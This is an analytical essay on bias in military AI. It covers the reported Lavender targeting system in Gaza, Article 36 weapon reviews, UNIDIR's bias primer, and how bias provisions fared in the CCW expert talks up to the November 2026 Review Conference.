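+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation with its sister outlet Local Call, reports the best-known real case. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described an AI system, Lavender, that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Lavender learned the features of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for the same features in the rest of the population. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as potential targets.

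A source who had worked with the team that trained the system said that the training data included civil defence workers, under a loose use of the term "Hamas operative". In the primer's terms, this is training data bias. A system trained on rescue workers' phone habits will flag other people with similar habits. According to the officers, it also flagged police, militants' relatives, people who shared an operative's name, and people whose phone had once belonged to an operative.

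About two weeks into the war, the sources said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets and judged 90 per cent of them to be affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of the list. If that rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, some 3,700 were there by mistake. The sampling error would be small, about 3.4 percentage points either way for a sample of 300, but the figure holds only for the cut-off in use at the time. One senior officer, "B.", said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and a lower threshold normally lets in more mistakes. And if the staff who checked the sample defined "affiliated" as loosely as the people who trained the system, they would have counted a rescue worker as correctly identified.

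B. described spending 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women. That check cannot catch a man who was wrongly marked. Acheson calls the underlying assumption that men are militants an act of gender-based violence. B. defended the system by pointing to human bias, expressing "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had just lost a friend. But the army could have used the machine's list and still reviewed the evidence properly. Another officer said it did not because junior militants were not worth the manpower.

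The IDF rejects this account. It told +972 Magazine that an analyst must independently examine every target. In a statement to the Guardian, it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict who is one, and described the tool as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence.

The evidence contradicts the army's position on whether such a system exists. Human Rights Watch cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and said it was first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool with the same underlying technology. How officers used the ratings is much less certain, because the claims about 20-second checks come from anonymous witnesses. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in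 Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the army gives them access to its systems.

Lavender only advises the people who decide on and carry out each attack, so it is not an autonomous weapon. The case is awkward for anyone who relies on intervention to secure control, because by the officers' account somebody could have stopped every strike, but the working routine gave them almost no reason to. If the army's version is right, a bias in the database would matter legally only where the analysts missed it. But the officers say the army had measured the error rate beforehand, in which case it could not call the errors unforeseen. Human Rights Watch concludes that acting on such outputs without enough scrutiny, and harming civilians as a result, would violate the laws of war and could amount to war crimes.

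### Why weapon reviews can miss bias

Article 36 requires a state to determine, when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The primer mistakenly places this article in "Additional Protocol I of the CCW". The ICRC records that it belongs to Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. This mistake could mislead a diplomat, because the two treaties have different members. The United States and Israel are parties to the CCW but have not ratified the 1977 protocol, so Article 36 does not bind them as a treaty rule.

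UNIDIR's criticism of weapons reviews holds despite the error. Arms control has tended to focus on a weapon and its intended uses, but many causes of bias lie in the system's history, including where its data came from, what setting its developers had in mind and how its commanders trained. A trial shows how a weapon performs only under the trial's conditions, so a weapon that relied on the background, as Shaya's radar network did, could pass a trial on a familiar range but might fail elsewhere.

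However, Article 36 covers the study and development of a weapon, so reviewers are not limited to trials and can also ask for the weapon's history. SIPRI suggests that they check whether the data represent the intended place of use and test whether results differ across demographic groups. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, points out that the article is one of the few IHL rules that apply in peacetime, when reviewers have more time for these checks.

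The obstacles are mostly practical. Private companies train many of the underlying models and keep their data secret, and some of SIPRI's technical experts thought that nobody could adequately audit a machine-learning system. After reviewers approve a system, its data may also go out of date as a war continues and people move. Software like Lavender might not be reviewed at all. Human Rights Watch does not count such tools as weapons, though a lawyer could argue that they are a "means or method of warfare".

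### Who can act on a bias

UNIDIR advises deciding whether a bias matters before trying to mitigate it. A minor, harmless bias may need no response, and removing some biases may introduce worse problems. The decision depends on values, so no technical test can settle it. If the bias needs correcting, people can narrow the system's use, redesign the system, or have a human make the difficult judgements. UNIDIR divides this work among developers, acquirers, regulators and testers, and operators.

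Developers of a munition that recognises surrender only by raised arms can add other gestures to its training data, but only if somebody tells them which gestures people use in a place they may never have visited. Surrender is also rare, so few images of it exist. For other kinds of data, the remedy has a different drawback. SIPRI's experts warned that representative data about a local population may require more surveillance of that population.

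The acquirer, usually a defence ministry, can refuse to buy the munition until it passes a test on several forms of surrender, or it can demand details of the training data and write rules of engagement that account for the gaps. The buyer has leverage because it has not yet paid, but it can only set requirements for problems it has thought of. SIPRI therefore wants procurement staff to learn where bias comes from.

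Regulators have the broadest power. They can ban such weapons or forbid their use against people, so that the weapons would not need to recognise surrender. Most of SIPRI's experts favoured something close to this for autonomous weapons. They would bar their use in populated areas and allow it only against objects that are military by nature, such as weapons depots. A narrower rule could require the munition to recognise surrender and leave developers to work out how. Testers could then find some failures before deployment, but only among the gestures they thought to try.

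The remaining option is for operators to keep the munition away from people or decline to use it. UNIDIR is right that this would work, whatever the cause of the bias. But operators cannot retrain the system and may know little about its data, and SIPRI leaves open whether they can reasonably be expected to look for bias during a fast-moving operation. They also answer to superiors who want results. B. said that when Lavender ran short of targets, superiors "really shouted at us".

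## Bias in the Geneva talks, 2018 to 2026

UNIDIR ended its primer with four questions for the diplomats in the GGE:

1. If governments regulate autonomous weapons instead of banning them, which organisations or agreements could best offer guidance on bias?
2. States develop and review weapons in secret. What practices could give confidence that they have found and dealt with the important biases?
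3. Would the remedies still work if a weapon lost communication, had trouble working with other systems or came under less human oversight?
4. How should training change so that operators and commanders understand a weapon's biases?

The first question sets aside a ban, and the other three rest on the assumption that people can manage bias well enough to use the weapons. The third question is the most awkward because one of UNIDIR's own remedies is to have a person make the difficult judgements, and that person needs a working link to the weapon. UNIDIR also suggested that understanding bias would help delegates with reliability and predictability, two terms they were already discussing in 2018 and still arguing about in 2026.

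### Little trace of the primer

No known text by a state or the GGE can be traced to the primer. The strongest claim for the relevance of UNIDIR's work comes from UNIDIR itself, which mapped its research to the GGE's discussions in 2021 and counted 15 in-depth studies of autonomous weapons since 2013 (UNIDIR, 2021). The mapping shows which research UNIDIR thought useful to delegates, but not whether they used it.

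Colijn and Podar's paper for Encode Justice addressed the primer's exact subject, for policymakers in the same talks, but did not cite it. They took their categories of bias from a 1996 article by Friedman and Nissenbaum. They recommended a different UNIDIR publication, *Does Military AI Have Gender?* by Katherine Chandler.

The primer could have influenced delegates who never cited it. Diplomats rarely footnote their speeches, and the GGE's first chair had spoken at the event that led to the primer. UNIDIR also meets delegates in person, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists four UNIDIR workshops during the GGE's last session alone. But newspapers were already reporting on biased algorithms by 2018, so a delegate who worried about skewed data could have picked up the idea elsewhere.

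In April 2018 the anthropologist Lucy Suchman criticized UNIDIR's previous primer, No. 8, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2018), a general introduction to AI. Her criticism is easily misattributed to the primer on bias. Primer No. 8 opened with AlphaGo Zero, a program that had mastered the board game Go, as evidence of rapid progress. In *Unpriming the pump*, Suchman (2018) replied that this success depended on a clear goal in a constrained setting that a computer can simulate, and that these conditions were reasons for caution about military use. She also objected to the leap in UNIDIR's argument that more intelligent systems could be granted more autonomy, which it made while conceding that existing methods had problems with predictability and reliability. Suchman thought delegates needed a careful account of AI's limits instead.

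The bias primer, published four months later, is largely such an account. There is no evidence that Suchman prompted it, and UNIDIR had already held its event on bias the previous October. One sentence in the primer is still open to her objection. In it, UNIDIR credits algorithms with letting autonomous systems respond to "ill-defined contexts", but the systems in its later examples go wrong in those contexts.

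### How bias entered the draft

In 2019 the GGE agreed on a list of risks for states to consider when they design and use autonomous weapons. Russia read it out again on 2 September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that day's meeting. The list named harm to civilians, unintended engagements, loss of control, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists. It was open-ended and did not name bias, though bias could cause a weapon to fire on the wrong person.

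Race and gender had become a distinct concern by 2021. The Global Observatory warned that AI might overlook women of colour and that facial recognition might make men stand out as targets, whether or not they were fighters. A group with partly covered faces, including women and children, might be classed as men of military age. More accurate facial recognition would make AI less likely to overlook women of colour, but it would not necessarily protect men who are not fighters, because a system can correctly recognise a man and still wrongly treat him as a fighter.

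By then, UNIDIR was studying gender norms in military AI. According to the Global Observatory, the research was meant to uncover gendered assumptions in machine-learning models and find ways to respond. This went further than the 2018 primer, which discussed gender mainly through the example of warehouse hiring.

The GGE began drafting its rolling text in 2024. The InterAgency Institute's *Human control, bias and risk* (2025), a project funded by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, examined the transcripts of that year's sessions and identified deadlocks over how to put each of the three concepts in its title into practice. Colijn and Podar report that by September 2024 the draft mentioned unwanted bias in data sets and unwanted automation bias.

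The wording then changed several times. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, states "should" do "as much as possible" to prevent and mitigate unintended bias, and the draft gives skewed data sets as an example. A separate line sets the same standard for automation bias. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reported that "prevent and mitigate" had replaced "detect, correct or mitigate", and that the draft no longer named AI models alongside data sets. The draft named AI models again by August 2026, but the loss of "detect" matters more, because an army can't mitigate a bias it hasn't detected.

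The word "unintended" lets states keep useful biases, such as a module that stops a weapon firing near a protected site. But it also excludes the deliberate bias Acheson warned about, where programmers code a weapon to treat a pattern of behaviour as suspicious. It is unclear whether a bias still counts as unintended once testers have found it and a commander uses the weapon anyway.

### What the draft covered

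The December draft has no definition of bias and no list of sources. Much of what UNIDIR called bias comes under other headings.

| Source of bias in the primer | Nearest provision in the December 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Training data | Bias in data sets, by name |
| Focus | Only the general term "unintended bias" |
| Processing | Only the general term "unintended bias" |
| Transfer context | Limits on targets, duration and area; realistic simulations |
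| Interpretation | Understandable interfaces; training in the weapon's limitations |

The draft also names automation bias, which is not one of the primer's five sources of bias. The overlap between the two documents does not prove that the drafters borrowed from the primer, because anyone writing rules for a complicated weapon would probably think of testing and training.

Colijn and Podar objected to the September 2024 draft because data sets and automation bias "do not cover the full spectrum". They distinguish bias that already exists in society, bias from a system's technical limits, and "emergent" bias, which appears after deployment as the world changes. The December 2025 version partly addresses their objection, because it presents data sets as only one example of unintended bias.

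Emergent bias is harder to fit under the draft's provisions. Suppose developers train a system to recognise an enemy's uniforms and the enemy changes them a year into the war. Nobody has altered the weapon, so the provision on reviewing modifications does not apply. The testing provisions cover the "entire life cycle", but only where applicable, and the draft sets no interval for repeating a test. Colijn and Podar call periodic reassessment the "absolute minimum", and their criticism still holds on this point.

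Testing can miss a bias in the data because developers commonly split one collection of examples at random, then train the system on one part and test it on the other. If the collection contains no pictures of people in wheelchairs, neither does the test, and the system may score 99 per cent without having to recognise anyone in a wheelchair. A useful test needs examples from elsewhere. The "realistic simulations" that the draft calls for could supply these examples, if their builders know what the original collection lacked.

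Another of their proposals, to make the software or parts of it open source, would help outsiders look for bias, but armed forces are unlikely to accept it. The December draft does little to address UNIDIR's second question. It only encourages states to exchange practices on legal reviews voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

The third question has a partial answer. States should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A shutdown timer would work without a radio link and limit the harm from a bias, but it would not correct the bias.

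### Should, must or neither

The GGE held its last session under this mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On the second day, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to preserve the references to preventing and mitigating bias and to leave improvements for later negotiations. Delegations debated the two paragraphs the next day.

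India supported both, noting that together they covered bias in algorithms, in data and in people's use of machines. Armenia also wanted to keep them. Türkiye had "no difficulty" with them because they recommended measures without guaranteeing a result, but it added that the measures should not discourage AI models that can withstand jamming or a loss of communication. UNIDIR had raised a different concern when it asked whether remedies for bias would still work without a communication link.

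The most detailed objections in the United Nations transcript came from the United States. Its delegate argued that the paragraphs were not tied to the use of autonomous weapons or to IHL, that "prevent" duplicated "mitigate", and that "as much as possible" was unwarranted while state practice was at such an early stage. The American alternative kept a provision on bias, under which states should mitigate unintended bias that may increase the risk of a weapon engaging civilians or civilian objects. The delegate also suggested moving automation bias to the measures on accountability, since it is a problem for personnel. The United Kingdom found this suggestion helpful.

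The American wording improves on the chair's draft by including a standard for deciding which deviations matter. But it would leave out some biases with serious legal consequences. It would not cover a munition that fails to recognise a local gesture of surrender, because the people endangered are fighters, not civilians. It might also not cover a system that undercounts bystanders near a lawful target, because the system does not select the bystanders as targets.

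Ireland and the ICRC answered the more general complaint that parts of the draft went beyond IHL. They pointed to the CCW's protocol on mines, which adds specific restrictions to the general law, and Ireland noted that it even contains technical design specifications. The protocol is good evidence that the CCW may do more than restate existing law, but it doesn't show that any particular measure against bias is wise. Ireland also stressed that "should" does not create an obligation in any case.

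At a later meeting that day, Ukraine's delegate told the United Nations group that states "must" mitigate bias because doing so is part of the precautions an armed force is obliged to take. The underlying disagreement with the United States is whether the law already requires such measures. Ukraine has the better case where a bias is likely to send fire at civilians and somebody could feasibly correct it. Its argument does not cover every bias, since a bias that only makes a weapon waste ammunition breaks no rule on precautions.

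Peru and Chile took positions in between. Peru proposed replacing "as much as possible" with "to the extent feasible", which is closer to the language of the law on precautions. Chile described the paragraph on unintended bias as a requirement of due diligence, not a guarantee that no bias remains. It also cautioned that the risk of automation bias can't by itself settle who is accountable in a particular case. Otherwise, presumably, an operator could escape blame by citing automation bias, or a court could assume it without evidence.

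In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots told the GGE that people can reduce algorithmic bias but not eliminate it, and that the consequences for marginalised groups would be extremely grave. It therefore wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. UNIDIR had also written that nobody can remove bias entirely, but it left the choice between a ban and regulation to governments. The campaign's conclusion also depends on the premise that the remaining bias would be unacceptable even where a human soldier would do worse. Many of the campaign's supporters hold that premise on moral grounds, so error rates alone would not change their minds. The December draft already contained a weaker version of the proposed ban, a recommendation that states restrict these weapons to "military objects".

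### The paragraph next door

Russia and China objected to a neighbouring provision, under which weapons should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Russia said it did not understand what some of these terms meant or how states would apply them. China wanted to delete all of them except "reliable", to avoid interfering in countries' domestic affairs.

Weakening that provision would also affect bias. Italy argued that understanding how a system reaches an outcome helps people identify its biases, and called explainability necessary for mitigating unintended ones. "Necessary" is too strong, because testers can find that a weapon misidentifies certain people without knowing why. Without that knowledge, though, they would struggle to say whether the fault will recur elsewhere. Mexico said that potential algorithmic bias requires trials that reflect the unpredictability of real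 combat.

The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, circulated a revised draft on 3 September, one day before the end of the talks, and it still covered bias. According to the United Nations transcript, the main changes he described to delegates included none to the paragraphs on bias. Armenia welcomed the retention of safeguards on "reliability and bias". Another delegation said it attached particular importance to preserving the provisions on unintentional bias and automation bias.

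Delegates kept changing the draft after that. On the afternoon of 4 September, Türkiye referred to the paragraph on legal reviews as paragraph 37, though it had been paragraph 38 the day before. Türkiye also said for the record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data sets. The chair then stopped the clock so that delegates could finish the text that evening. They adopted the report by consensus, as the United Nations (2026) transcript of a later meeting confirms.

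The Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia had the words "predictable" and "reliable" removed. Those words were in the neighbouring provision, so their removal does not show whether the bias paragraphs were also removed. The adopted report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, probably kept some wording on bias, because many states wanted it and the United States had asked to reword it rather than delete it, but this is unconfirmed. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

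### An instrument of unknown force

The CCW's Review Conference met from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what should happen next. Halfway through, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That is more than three quarters of the CCW's membership if all of them are parties, but it was not enough because the conference decides by consensus. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. A diplomat quoted in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) said that military powers had imposed many obstacles.

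The conference instead told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. It left open whether that would be a binding protocol or a political declaration. Ukraine's "must" on bias would bind the states that joined a protocol, but neither "must" nor "should" would create a legal duty in a declaration. Either way, the consensus rule would let any single party keep bias out of the text.
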